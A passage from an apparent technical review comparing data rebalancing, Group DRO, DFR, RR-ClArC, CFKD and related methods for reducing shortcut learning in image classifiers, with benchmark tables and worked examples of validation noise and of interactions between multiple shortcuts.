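Averaged over all seven datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than a point under any rule for choosing settings. This is weaker evidence about shortcuts than it seems, because the environments in six of the datasets differ in how the images look, such as photographs and cartoons, but probably not in how their features relate to the label. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that later benchmarks have given mixed results, with ordinary training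 sometimes matching or beating methods designed to improve on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

### How far plain rebalancing gets

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested two forms of rebalancing. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws those from small groups more often. Either method can balance the groups, which requires shortcut labels, or only the classes, which doesn't. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the best of 50 random settings, averaged over five runs.

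| Method | Shortcut labels for training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Reweighting classes | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
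| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Subsampling the groups did about as well as Group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, and it trained about seven times faster. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 images, so subsampling keeps 224 of the 4,795. On CelebA it keeps about 3%.

All these results depend on shortcut labels in the validation data. When the researchers chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, Group DRO's mean over the four datasets fell 14.9 points to 65.6%. Ordinary training tuned with shortcut labels reached 73.5%, so the labels helped more in choosing settings than in training. A developer who can label only a few hundred examples should therefore probably put them in the validation set.

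None of the methods in the table is a penalty, and comparing them with penalties from other papers would be misleading because results for the same method vary widely between studies. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave worst-group accuracies of 60.0%, 68.8%, 70.8%, 74.9% and 85.5% in five studies. The last figure is higher than Puli and colleagues got with any output penalty they tested on the same dataset. Only comparisons within a study are very informative. In Müller and Berens's study, adding a distance correlation penalty to rebalancing gave a large gain on only one of three datasets.

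Subsampling also has an advantage over reweighting when a network can memorise its training data. In the linear example with 990 ordinary examples, ten exceptions and 900 noise inputs, the max-margin solution must give every example a margin of at least 1, no matter how often it is sampled during training. Reweighting therefore leaves the solution unchanged and helps only if training stops early. In a similar artificial task, Idrissi and colleagues found that reweighting worked only with carefully timed early stopping.

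Subsampling that dataset leaves ten ordinary examples and ten exceptions, and the weight on the shortcut drops to zero. But the model can now memorise all 20 from their noise with a squared weight of about 0.022 (20/900), compared with 1 for using the core feature. It would then be right on only about 56% of new examples. Rebalancing removes the reason to use the shortcut, but it can't add exceptions, and a model needs enough of them to learn the core feature. On Waterbirds, though, the network had already learned a lot about birds from ImageNet.

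### Eight exceptions to train on and two to tune on

The reproducibility study compares a penalty with rebalancing where exceptions are very scarce and the networks have no pretraining. It uses five datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Bright or dark square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
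| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer metastases in the tissue or not | Colour tint, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Primordial or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four has a symmetric and an asymmetric version. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut appears in half of one class and 2% of the other. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, so the smallest groups have eight training images and two validation images. Follicles keeps its natural proportions, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

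The researchers trained one ResNet-18 per dataset version in the ordinary way, then tried to correct each model with five methods. RR-ClArC penalises the slope of the output along the shortcut's direction in a hidden layer. P-ClArC has no penalty and gives every image the same value along the same kind of direction. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, here eight. The methods also included Group DRO.

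The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new exceptions. An image generator edits each image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher then classifies the result. If the teacher still assigns the original class, the edit must have changed something irrelevant, so CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but these experiments used a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD indirect access to data that the other methods did not have.

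The table shows the average of the four groups' accuracies. Where there are two figures, the first uses true shortcut labels and the second uses labels inferred by clustering saliency maps.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 91.5 |
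| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 | 86.6 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 79.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 75.4 |
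| Follicles | 72.5 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 83.9 |

With true labels, the penalty raised accuracy by 14 points on average, compared with 4 for DFR and 7 for Group DRO. It beat DFR on seven of the nine dataset versions. These results are the best evidence that a penalty can outperform rebalancing when exceptions are rare. But the penalty only partly fixed the problem. On symmetric Squares, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 53.6%, while CFKD reached 88.3%.

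The comparison also put DFR at a disadvantage, because DFR works best with images that the network hasn't seen. The researchers used training images so that every method had the same data, but the networks already classified most of those images perfectly. The loss was close to zero, which left little for retraining to correct. Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage, because the researchers applied it to finished networks instead of training with it from the start. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network still misclassified some of them, DFR scored three points higher than the penalty. However, the Follicles test set has only about 150 images, so chance could explain the difference.

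Inferred labels reduced the penalty's average gain from 15 to 12 points on the five dataset versions that had them. On Follicles, the penalty then made the network worse than before. The labels came from a clustering method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by the features the network used. A person then decides which clusters reflect a shortcut. SpRAy worked well only on Squares. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender. Even the usable labels took extensive tuning by researchers who already knew what the shortcut was.

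### Why a larger search made things worse

The researchers chose settings by average group accuracy on the validation images, which avoids the bias towards weak penalties but is very noisy. In a rare group of two images, one more correct answer raises the group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the four-group average by 12.5. In a symmetric dataset's common group of 98, one more correct answer raises the average by about 0.26 points, so a single face from a rare group can affect the average more than dozens from a common one.

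The more settings a developer tries, the more likely one will look good by luck. A model that is right on only half of the exceptions has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four in the validation set right. If a developer tries 50 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets all four right is 96%.

RR-ClArC's many settings include the hidden layer, the way of computing the shortcut's direction, the exact form of the penalty, and λ, which the researchers varied from 0.1 to 10 million. On symmetric CelebA Smiling with inferred labels, the chosen model scored 57.0%, but the model ranked twelfth on the validation data would have done about as well as the best model with true labels. On Follicles with inferred labels, choosing a model by validation accuracy was no better than choosing at random. Luck also affected the results on symmetric Squares, where RR-ClArC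 did better with inferred labels than with true ones, although the two sets of labels were almost identical.

P-ClArC had the same problem. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, its test accuracy was highest with the projection at layer 6, but layer 1 scored best on the validation images. DFR and Group DRO had few settings to tune, so there were fewer chances to pick one that failed but scored well on validation by luck. The researchers suggest this is why Group DRO's gains were steadier.

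The search also takes a lot of computing time. The penalty made each pass through the data 10% to 100% slower, and some runs needed over 200 passes, compared with at most 25 for P-ClArC. Group DRO sometimes needed more than a thousand. The datasets were small, though, so no run took longer than two hours. CFKD required the most computation of the five methods because it needs an image generator and four edited versions of every image.

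### When there are no exceptions to rebalance

If every waterbird in the training set appears over water and every landbird over land, no weighting of the images can break the link. The formula that Makar and colleagues use for reweighting would divide by zero. The data also cannot show which feature is the core one, because bird and background predict the label equally well on every image. Something other than the training labels has to identify the shortcut, and the methods differ in what that is:

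| Method | What identifies the shortcut | Can it work without exceptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing groups, DFR, Group DRO | Shortcut labels | No, every group needs examples |
| Penalty on the size of outputs | Nothing | No, in the tests so far |
| Penalty on differences between environments | A link to the label that varies between environments | No, because the link must vary |
| Penalty on input gradients | A mask on each image | Yes |
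| RR-ClArC | Shortcut labels | Yes, if one class has images with and without the shortcut |
| CFKD | A teacher who judges edited images | Yes |

On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty worked without any training images that broke the link between the shortcut and the label, because the mask marked where the shortcut was. Dreyer and colleagues tested an intermediate case. They planted the shortcut in only part of one class, so no images in the other class had it. Rebalancing was therefore impossible, but comparing images with and without the shortcut within the first class still gave RR-ClArC a direction to penalise.

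In these cases, a developer with a mask can alter the marked pixels instead of using a penalty. Heo and colleagues found this more effective than the gradient penalty alone on all three of their datasets. With either method, a wrong mask or label will suppress the wrong feature, and the training data contain no exceptions that could reveal the mistake.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

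Rebalancing and penalties that target a particular shortcut leave any others in place. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* introduces the UrbanCars dataset to measure what happens to those others. Each image shows a car on a background, with another object to the car's right. The task is to tell urban cars (such as sedans) from country cars (such as trucks). In training, the background matches the car in 95% of images, with alleys for urban cars and forest roads for country cars. The object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, independently matches the car in 95%. The test set is balanced.

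The researchers calculate average accuracy with the groups weighted as in training, then measure how far accuracy falls when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are. A simple model shows why all three drops must be measured. Suppose a network recognises the type of car correctly 80% of the time, independently of the shortcuts. The weights that best fit the training data are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the car and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for each shortcut. When the shortcuts disagree, they cancel and the prediction depends on the car. If a method removes only the background's influence, the object's 2.94 always outweighs the car's 1.39, so the prediction follows the object even when it is misleading.

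| Test images | Share of training data | Accuracy with both shortcuts | Accuracy without the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts match | 90.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the background misleads | 4.75% | 80% | 100% |
| Only the object misleads | 4.75% | 80% | 0% |
| Both mislead | 0.25% | 0% | 0% |

Average accuracy, with groups weighted as in training, falls only from 97.9% to 95%. The background gap disappears, but the object gap grows from 18 points to 95. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reflect this change because it is zero both before and after. Rebalancing by background alone would have the same effect as a perfect penalty on the background. Balancing both shortcuts would avoid the problem, but a training set of 8,000 images has only ten in each of the two rarest groups, so subsampling would keep only 80 images.

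The researchers tested methods from four families on UrbanCars. Some, including spectral decoupling, use no information about the shortcuts. Others alter known shortcuts in the images, use shortcut labels, or infer those labels. The researchers report that methods designed to combat shortcuts reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on another. Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, uses a different image alteration for each known shortcut, and they report that it avoids this trade-off.

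They found a similar problem in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding such a watermark to the test images lowered a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. A second ResNet-50 was trained on images with altered textures, which should make it rely less on texture, and the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points. But the watermark lowered this network's overall accuracy by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the standard network, and raised its average predicted probability of "carton" by 4.9 points, compared with 7.6. ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so the larger gain on cartons is weak evidence that suppressing texture made the network rely more on the watermark.

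Suppressing one shortcut can also weaken others. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. These traces can help a network guess what a picture shows, because some subjects appear more often with certain settings. The researchers gave each ImageNet class its own compression setting and applied it to a growing share of that class's training images. As the share grew, the trained networks became more sensitive to compression and better at encoding traces they had not been trained on, such as resizing and the make of the camera.

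Stojnić and colleagues then added a linear layer to pretrained image networks and trained it against an adversary that tried to identify the compression setting. This made the networks less sensitive to compression and also to traces that the adversary did not target. They suggest that networks use a broad class of low-level signals instead of a separate cue for each setting. A fire hydrant and an alley have no such signal in common, so a network that stops using one as a cue can still use the other.
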